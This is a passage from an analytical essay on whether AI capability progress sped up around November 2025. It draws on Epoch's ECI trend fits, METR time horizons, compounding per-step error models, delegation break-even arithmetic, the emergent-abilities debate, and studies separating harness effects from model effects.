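| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
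| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A pace that keeps rising, gently or steeply depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | A pace that becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

For time horizons, y is already a logarithm, so a single straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

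Epoch measured the forecast errors over several periods but decided beforehand to judge the forecasts by their errors at six months. Six months is long enough for a real forecast and short enough to leave a reasonable number of tests. For the ECI, the first forecasts used only models released up to June 2024.

It also prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record on release, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best score available on each day. The fourth also used daily scores but joined successive records with straight lines. This last version deals with Lewis's objection about frequent small releases, because it has one value per day and ends at the same height however many releases there are.

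Progress sped up on three of the four measures, whichever way Epoch prepared the data. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models. Epoch therefore found an "inflection point" in two of the four senses, a level jump and a slope change.

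The exact shape of the acceleration is less certain. On any one measure, several other accelerating curves predicted about as well as the winning one, so the data can't rule out a gradual speedup. Epoch also chose its eight curves after reasoning models had become famous for doing well, so hindsight slightly favors the winning curve. And "reasoning model" is a convenient label for several changes that arrived within a few months of one another.

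WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and laboratories have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis might have missed a real acceleration.

The exception matters because the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. AI laboratories have worked hardest on these subjects, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

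### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI has since repeated the ECI part of the analysis with data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The two fitted lines also give the size of the jump. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the other was at about 132.6. That gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace, or four months at the new one. None of Willison's three inflection points is near that date.

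In late 2025, Epoch AI gave different rates, about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. It drew a single connected line with one bend through all the record-setting models. Such a line can't jump, so a sudden rise makes the slope steeper, which probably explains why the later rate was a little higher than in the newer analysis. The earlier rate was also higher, partly because Epoch's late-2025 analysis went back to December 2021 and so included the rapid climb to GPT-4. The newer one starts at GPT-4, just before a year in which the record hardly moved.

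The two sets of figures are compatible. The late-2025 analysis gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 after it. The date of the bend was much less certain, anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. The flat year after GPT-4 makes the old pace sensitive to GPT-4's score, but not enough to remove the bend. That score could easily be three points too high. If it is, the old pace was about 7 points a year from start to finish, still only half the new one.

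### METR's November update

Time horizons have grown faster too. METR's original estimate was that they doubled every seven months, or rose about 3.3-fold a year. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues puts the pace much higher. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold rise each year:

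2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

A constant doubling time appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The update therefore shows that the faster pace has continued, but not that progress has sped up again.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, a METR employee noted that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the best model would reach somewhat less than 20 hours, about half a working week, by the end of 2026. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but the old trend clearly predicted too little progress.

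The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the chart while allowing for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. A consistent error of a plausible size could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If an error multiplies every horizon h by the same factor k, then

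log₂(kh) = log₂ k + log₂ h

and the whole line moves up or down without becoming steeper. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler gives one possible case, which the public data can't settle: METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

Models did much worse when the work needed judgement. They failed to design useful tests of AI and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's account. METR had seen a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information.

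For MIT Technology Review, the central question was how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. These results show what the models can do now, so METR would need to repeat the tests on later models to find out how quickly judgement is improving.

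Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the charts also exaggerate progress on ordinary research work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers for the newest models imply that OpenAI's agents could complete jobs of about 12 minutes at that success rate. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

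This is good evidence that a time horizon of a week doesn't mean an agent can be trusted with a week of real work, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of progress. Naam compares the internal figures with extrapolations and forecasts, whereas METR's own measurements use the same tasks for every model. Staff choose what to give an agent, and they may give it harder jobs as it improves, so the success rate could stay level while the models got much better. Some of the jobs may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam lists and answers.

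### Where the leaps fall on the curve

The table compares the ECI score of each release that people remember with the score that Epoch's line for reasoning models gives for a record-setting model on the same date. About nine in ten record-setting models should score between three points below the line and four or five points above it.

| Model | Released | ECI | Trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
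| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |

GPT-5, which disappointed many people, and Fable 5, which astonished Willison, were both almost exactly on the line. Opus 4.5, which he credits most for the first inflection point, was more than four points below it and no better than GPT-5, released fifteen weeks earlier.

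The line depends partly on the scores in the table, so some of this agreement is automatic. A stricter check fits a straight line to only the seven records that reasoning models set before November 2025. That line rises by about 12.7 points a year and predicts 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, which matches its actual score. On the ECI, then, progress neither jumped nor changed pace in November 2025.

There was a burst of progress, though. Between August and the middle of November, the record rose by only 0.3 points, falling well behind the trend. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro then raised it by 4.8 points in less than four weeks, about as much as it usually gains in four months. People who noticed a big difference between October and December were right, but progress over the whole autumn averaged out to the usual pace.

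The ECI may be the wrong measure of what programmers noticed, because it covers many subjects and they were using coding agents. METR's time horizons are closer to that kind of work. If horizons double every 3.6 months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, a model released on the same day as Opus 4.5 should have had a horizon of about four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. This doesn't show a jump either, though the interval around the estimate is too wide to rule one out.

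The scores also differ from the judgments of the staff Anthropic surveyed in February. The ECI rose 3 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 and 5 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but none of the staff rated the second step above the first. Each score has an error of about two points, so the ECI may have the order wrong. Or Opus 4.5 may have improved most at something the index hardly measures, such as working for a long time inside a harness.

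The pace may have risen a little during 2026. The line through the seven early records predicts 160.1 for Fable 5, which scored 2.4 points higher, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.2 points above its own prediction. All six records since November 2025 are on or above that line. But Fable 5's score alone has an interval of about three points either way, and by mid-August no later model in Epoch's data had scored higher than Fable 5. In June, METR, which had some extra information from Anthropic, described Mythos 5 as consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement".

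Fable 5 was an ordinary advance for the field as a whole but a level jump for people who mainly used Claude. It scored less than 1 point more than GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been out since April, but nearly 5 points more than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released twelve days earlier.

Willison's third inflection point, in games and 3D modelling, came after Epoch's latest data. Newer ECI scores or METR time horizons wouldn't help much in judging it, since neither measures whether a game is fun.

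### Todd's question

In spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether progress had sped up a second time. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and announced Mythos two months later. He thought an acceleration led by Anthropic was possible, but that it was too early to tell.

His best evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. On Epoch's version, outside estimates put Mythos close to the trend. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agent tasks. A commenter had a simpler explanation, that both results came from the same Anthropic scores, but one chart compared Mythos only with earlier Claude models while the other also included models from OpenAI and Google.

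Revenue also seemed to support an acceleration. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But combined growth can speed up even when neither company's growth does. If one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold every year, the total goes from 100 to 370 and then to 1,810. Its growth rises from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold because the faster-growing company makes up more of it. Todd recognized this and wanted to know whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it was the larger company.

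He also looked at computing prices, which had risen 30% in four months after years of falling. He thought AI was helping researchers too little to explain Mythos. He suspected that Mythos was either a fluke, perhaps with some catching up by Anthropic, or the product of an unusually large training run.

Later evidence supports the part about catching up. On Epoch's public scores, Anthropic's best models gained about 11 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, then about 23 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace, but it started more than four points below the trend and ended on it, so the frontier's overall rate of progress barely changed.

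METR, with much better access, has since reached a similar figure of 1.9 times for Anthropic's internal index, as EconoTimes reports in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up in overall capabilities, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, called the finding the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little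 of the assessment.

The published index scores are consistent with more than one shape of change. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a substantial jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. dprkay concedes that METR's analysis rules out a jump with no change of slope, but a jump combined with a smaller change of slope would put the lasting acceleration below a factor of 1.9. Epoch's public scores have the same ambiguity. Anthropic's Opus models gained about 15 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, only slightly faster than the field, and much of the remaining gain came with the step to Fable 5.

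Todd had also hoped for better estimates of how much AI helps researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides a small one that compares two models directly. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, of a kind that suits AI. The result supports the impression that Fable 5 was much more useful than Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, but an improvement of that size could still be part of the existing trend.

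By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI, according to Hong. For a record-setting model released in mid-November, Epoch's line predicts a score of about 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. If Anthropic has kept up its doubled pace since catching up with its rivals, new records should start to rise above the line. Several in a row near the top of that interval would mean the field as a whole had sped up again.

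## How can steady improvement feel like a sudden leap?

The models of November 2025 were close to the existing trend on the ECI and METR's time horizons, yet many programmers felt that coding agents had suddenly started working. Both can be true because an agent's job usually has many steps, and a small improvement in each step can greatly increase how often the whole job succeeds.

### A hundred steps in a row

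Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent succeeds at each with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task. Its chance of finishing is

P = p^100

The table shows what happens as the failure rate per step halves three times. The last column gives the number of steps the agent can complete with 50% probability.

| Failures per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
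| 2% | 13% | 34 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 |

Accuracy on a single step rises from 98% to 99.75%, in gains that get smaller each time. Meanwhile the agent goes from nearly always failing the whole task to usually finishing it, and the length it can manage doubles with each row. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

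H = ln(s) / ln(p)

They point out that time horizons can therefore keep doubling even while gains in single-step accuracy shrink.

One study tested how models cope with long tasks by removing every difficulty except length. Each model got a list assigning numbers to many five-letter words, then had to keep a running total as it received words one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But among models answering without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 words.

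In another version, models received all the words at once and could reason before answering. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5 would have made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 2,000. Someone checking individual steps would hardly have noticed the difference.

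### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that failures are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents do recover. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. If it catches and repairs a share r of its mistakes, and q is the failure rate per step, then

P = (1 − q(1 − r))^100

With q at 2% and no repairs, the agent finishes 13% of the time. If it repairs half its mistakes, it finishes 37% of the time, the same as if it had made half as many. So an agent can become much more reliable by noticing and repairing its mistakes, even if it makes as many as before.

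Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns, the model made more errors later. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. Reasoning may therefore have improved performance on long tasks by more than its effect on a single step would suggest.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, which can make the leap much smaller. Suppose the average failure rate is still 2% per step, but it is zero for half of the tasks and 4% for the other half. The agent finishes 51% of them. Halving the failure rate raises that only to 57%, because the agent already finished all the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones.

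The philosopher Toby Ord applied the simple version to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. If h is its 50% time horizon and t is the length of the task, its chance of success is

P = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks will complete a quarter of its two-day tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Ord thought the good fit suggested that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

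In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one more number, k:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the original half-life. Hamilton found k values of around 0.6 for AI models, which would mean that failures become less frequent as a task goes on and that success rates rise less sharply as the time horizon grows. For a task that an agent completes 13% of the time, three doublings of the time horizon would raise success to 26%, 42% and 56%, instead of the 37%, 61% and 78% expected when k is 1.

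Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that we can't tell from METR's curves whether failures become less frequent within a task. The curves would look the same if every task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were harder than others, a possibility Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao also tested directly whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. He gave the small model Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The model got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 attempts, but only in 573 when the same 24 steps began a chain of 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The effect was larger in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, which was tested with chains of 48 and 96 steps.

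These experiments tested small models on sums, but if coding agents behave similarly, their long tasks are harder than the individual steps suggest. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct halfway value, the model's error rate fell back to that of a short task. A programmer who learns to split up work and check it halfway could get a similar improvement without a new model.

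### When delegation starts to pay

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and if the agent fails, sorting out the mess and doing the job by hand takes another 90. Delegating saves time on average if

20 + 90(1 − P) < 60

This is true when P is above 5/9, or about 56%. Applied to the 100-step task, it gives these results:

| Success rate | Average time with the agent | Compared with 60 minutes by hand |
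|---|---|---|
| 13% | 98 minutes | 38 minutes lost |
| 37% | 77 minutes | 17 minutes lost |
| 61% | 55 minutes | 5 minutes saved |
| 78% | 40 minutes | 20 minutes saved |

The improvements from 13% to 37% and from 37% to 61% are about the same size, but only the second turns delegating from a loss into a gain. A sensible user wouldn't delegate the task at 13% or 37%, and might not notice the first improvement. After the second, the same user could reasonably start delegating every task of this kind. This is how an incremental improvement could move models across what Willison called "an invisible capability line".

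The threshold depends on how much time checking and failures take, as well as on the model. If good automated tests and an easy way to undo changes cut the time lost to a failure from 90 minutes to 45, delegation saves time on average when the agent succeeds on more than 11% of tasks. If checking is slow and the first stage takes 40 minutes instead of 20, the threshold is 78%. If a failure takes up 4,000 minutes, perhaps because a bug reaches customers, the threshold is 99%.

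For such demanding work, nobody can say with much confidence what length of task an agent can handle. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of METR's estimate.

This threshold alone does not explain November 2025, because people's tasks vary in length. With the same costs and a failure rate of 1% per step, an agent is worth using for 50 steps but not for 100. Halving the failure rate makes 100 steps worthwhile but not 200. Someone with tasks of every length would therefore find that agents gradually became useful for longer ones. For so many people to notice a change within a few weeks, either much everyday programming must be similar in length and difficulty, or something besides the models must have made their experiences coincide.

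### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about such sudden jumps before coding agents became popular. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" in 2022 for abilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly beyond a certain size or amount of computing power. Models' answers would be no better than guesses up to some scale, then much better.

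In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous ones show smooth and predictable improvement. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer to an arithmetic problem, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90%. Its score improves steadily if we count correct digits, but goes from 3% to 17% to 59% if we count only completely correct answers.

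But someone adding up an invoice has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five. If users need the whole answer, all-or-nothing scoring measures what they care about, and the jump in usefulness is real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, not only about the mathematics of the score. This doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who were denying that the model itself had changed abruptly.

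Some abilities may really appear abruptly during training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) examined snapshots of models at different stages of training. They replaced right-or-wrong scores on multiple-choice questions with two continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Even with these measures, performance began to improve only when the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level.

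*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found something similar in models trained to do addition from different random starting points. Even on a continuous measure, the models' results fell into two clusters instead of spreading out evenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that Schaeffer and colleagues' statistical test can miss obvious jumps. For example, four models of increasing size could score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% without passing the test's threshold for emergence.

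*Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of the jumps as contested in October 2026. The evidence supports the view that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump survives a change of metric, question set and prompt, and researchers can find a mechanism for it inside the model. The reports about November 2025 have not gone through such checks. The studies that found real jumps also followed models as they grew or trained, whereas users see only the finished releases.

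### How often people look

Someone who tries AI once a year will see bigger changes than someone who uses it every day, even if progress is steady. If the failure rate per step halves every four months, success on the 100-step task rises from 13% to 78% over a year. A person who tries it only at the beginning and end sees a useless tool become a good one, while a person who tries it every month never sees a rise of more than seven percentage points from one month to the next, which would be hard to notice from a handful of attempts.

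*An AI Odyssey, Part 4* compares a programmer's own estimates of the help from agents at only two dates, about half a year apart. The estimate tripled, but two estimates can't show whether the rise was gradual or sudden. The programmer also suspected that neither reflected the agents' full capability, so some of the increase may have come from learning to use them better.

This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the people who reported a leap were regular users. Paul Ford, a writer and former software executive whom Willison quotes, had found Claude Code helpful all along but thought it "suddenly got much better" in November. Another regular user, writing in Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, had used coding agents extensively for six to nine months. He also noticed a jump, but it seemed to come at least several weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November.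 He suspected that a small change to the product had produced large gains, "real (or perceived)".

Programmers' free time over the December holidays may also explain the delay. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios in *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"* (2026) that the improvement in the models was noticeable but not huge, and that she thought the break was the real catalyst. *November Inflection* (2026), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also says that the break reinforced the change. People with a free week can attempt larger projects, and some may have discovered in December what agents had been able to do for months.

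Enthusiasm also spreads, so the number of reports overstates the independent evidence. Axios and *November Inflection* quote the same sentence by Willison about the invisible capability line. Willison has collected posts about that November under a single tag, and introduced one by the data scientist Max Woolf as "another in the genre". Woolf's opinion has some weight because he had been sceptical of coding agents and tried to defeat the newer models with tasks that would have taken him months. But people who noticed no change had less reason to write about it, and readers who had heard that agents finally worked were more likely to try them again.

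Toner's account fits the timing best. Shared free time and enthusiasm can explain why people with different kinds of work noticed a leap at about the same moment, which the usefulness threshold alone can't. They explain the finished projects people described less well.

### A change of software that felt like a change of model

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the models. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep messages short, which made Claude's coding worse. Programmers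 who used the same models directly, without that software, were unaffected.

Users were right that something had got worse, but those who blamed the model were wrong about the cause. Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first in its own use and evaluations. A broader set of tests later showed that the instruction to be brief had lowered one score by 3%. If a few changes to a harness can make the same model feel less intelligent, other changes could make a new model seem like a bigger improvement than it is.

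### How to separate the model from the harness

The way to find out is to test an old and a new model in both an old and a new harness. The success rates in this table are invented:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 45% |
| New model | 50% | 75% |

If a new model alone adds 10 points and a new harness alone adds 5, but together they add 35, the remaining 20 points come from the combination and shouldn't be credited to either one. This could easily happen, because laboratories may train a model to work well in their own harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a design that also repeats each run, since the same model in the same harness can get different scores by chance.

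Nobody appears to have published this exact test for the models of November 2025, but several experiments cover parts of it. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argued that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR had missed this improvement because it used its own harness. METR checked this in February 2026 in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a harness in which the model proposes several actions and rates them before choosing one.

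Neither commercial harness gave a significantly longer time horizon. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time, and Codex beat Triframe only 14.5% of the time. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code hardly changed its result.

This is good evidence against the post's claim for METR's tasks. But METR's agents work alone, whereas people normally use Claude Code interactively and correct it as they go. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. The experiment also compared different harnesses at a single point in time, so it can't show how much Claude Code improved during 2025.

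Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran the same Qwen model in 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, Alibaba's counterpart to Claude Code, and gave each version 50 programming tasks twice. The model solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with no significant upward trend across releases, and one of the earliest versions scored highest, at 39%. Average token use per task rose by more than 70% between the early and late releases. With only 50 tasks, the study could have missed a modest improvement, and later releases might have helped a newer model more.

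Other comparisons mostly support the same conclusion. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed public results from two coding benchmarks ("scaffold" is another word for harness). Among models and harnesses that appeared in several combinations, the model accounted for 81% to 91% of the variation in agents' ability, the harness for 5% to 14%, and the particular pairing for 4% to 5%. These shares depend on which systems people submitted. A leaderboard that includes both old and new models will make the choice of model look more important than it is between two successive releases.

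The averages also hide some large differences. Bulut cites an analysis in which the same model's score varied by up to 30 points between harnesses. In his own data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with a harness from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that harness, compared with 38% to 39% with two others.

The harness often affects token use more than success. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. It linked the extra tokens to turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor ran a new command. A user supervising the agent has to wait through these turns.

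A better harness can lower the usefulness threshold even if the agent succeeds no more often. If it cuts the time for delegating and checking from 20 minutes to 10, delegation saves time at success rates above 44% instead of 56%. A programmer would notice this change, even though it wouldn't appear in a benchmark that records only success.

To test the claims about November 2025 properly, researchers could run both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in the September and December 2025 versions of Claude Code. They would need to measure the programmers' time as well as the agents' success, without telling the programmers which model or version they were using. If Sonnet 4.5 came close to Opus 4.5 in the December version, the harness would explain most of the improvement. The model would explain it if Opus 4.5 did almost as well in the September version as in the December one.

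## Did the gains come from more computing power, new training methods or AI-assisted research?

If such a test showed that most of the improvement came from the model, we would still want to know why Opus 4.5 was a better model than Sonnet 4.5. Greater scale is one possible cause, and capability gained that way is still real, though people sometimes treat the two as alternatives. A programmer whose bug is fixed has no reason to care whether the model found it thanks to a clever idea or to ten times the computing power.

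The cause does matter for how long fast progress can last. There are five main candidates:

| Possible cause | What changes | If this is the main cause, fast progress should last |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining compute | The laboratory trains a larger model on more text | As long as the company can keep multiplying its spending on chips |
| Reinforcement learning | The model practises on tasks with checkable answers | Until this practice takes up a large share of the compute |
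| Compute spent while answering | The model reasons for longer or makes more attempts | Until longer answers cost more than they are worth |
| Better algorithms | The same compute produces a better model | As long as researchers keep finding improvements |
| AI-assisted research | AI helps researchers find those improvements sooner | Possibly much longer, because each better model speeds up work on the next |

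Compute here means the amount of calculation. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Several causes usually operate at once, and their effects multiply. Researchers often combine two of them into "effective compute":

E = C × A

Suppose that training compute triples in a year and algorithms get five times as much out of each calculation. Effective compute then rises 15-fold, and the new model performs like one that would have needed 15 times the compute with last year's methods. Measured in logarithms, algorithms contributed about 60% of that growth (ln 5 / ln 15). *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that the real share is similar, with perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress coming from something other than more training compute and data.

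### GPT-4.5 and pretraining

GPT-4.5 is the nearest thing to a test of pretraining on its own. According to Karpathy, OpenAI used about ten times as much pretraining compute as for GPT-4, and it did not train the model to reason before answering. OpenAI's announcement in February 2025 compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small and much cheaper reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
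|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, and its most useful gain was in factual knowledge. But the small reasoning model far outperformed it on mathematics and software. In Karpathy's blind poll, most voters preferred GPT-4's writing to GPT-4.5's on four of the five prompts.

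The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called GPT-4.5 a "nothing burger" and took it as a sign that scaling alone was running out, but Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, took it as evidence that scaling still worked. Karpathy had expected little improvement in reasoning because OpenAI had not trained the model for it. OpenAI charged 30 times GPT-4o's price for the text a user sends.

They disagreed less about what GPT-4.5 could do than about what to expect from ten times the compute. Researchers describe the effect of scale with a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

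L = a × C^(−b)

With b = 0.05, a plausible value, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, whether it is the first such increase or the fifth. This fits both the believer's point that the improvement keeps coming and the sceptic's point that each equal step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. But the formula doesn't show how much more useful a model becomes when its loss falls by 11%.

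GPT-4.5 doesn't isolate the effect of compute either. OpenAI had two years to improve its methods after GPT-4, so compute can't explain all of the difference between the two models, and GPT-4o already included some of those improvements. GPT-4.5 also doesn't show what reasoning training would add to a model that large, and size and reasoning training might well do more together than separately. I therefore read it as good evidence that pretraining alone didn't cause the later jump in coding and mathematics, but as weak evidence about whether pretraining still matters.

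### Why the boost from reinforcement learning might fade

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, five months before GPT-4.5. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast as other models. One explanation is that laboratories had spent so little on training models to reason that they could increase this training greatly without a much larger budget.

That can't continue. Suppose a laboratory's total training compute quadruples every year, and it gradually moves half of that compute to reinforcement learning.

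| Year | Total compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 2 | 400 | 10% | 40 | 40-fold |
| 3 | 1,600 | 50% | 800 | 20-fold |
| 4 | 6,400 | 50% | 3,200 | 4-fold |

Compute for reinforcement learning grows much faster than the budget for two years, and after that it can grow only as fast as the budget. If capability depends on how many times this compute has multiplied, progress should slow in year 4, though earlier gains would remain.

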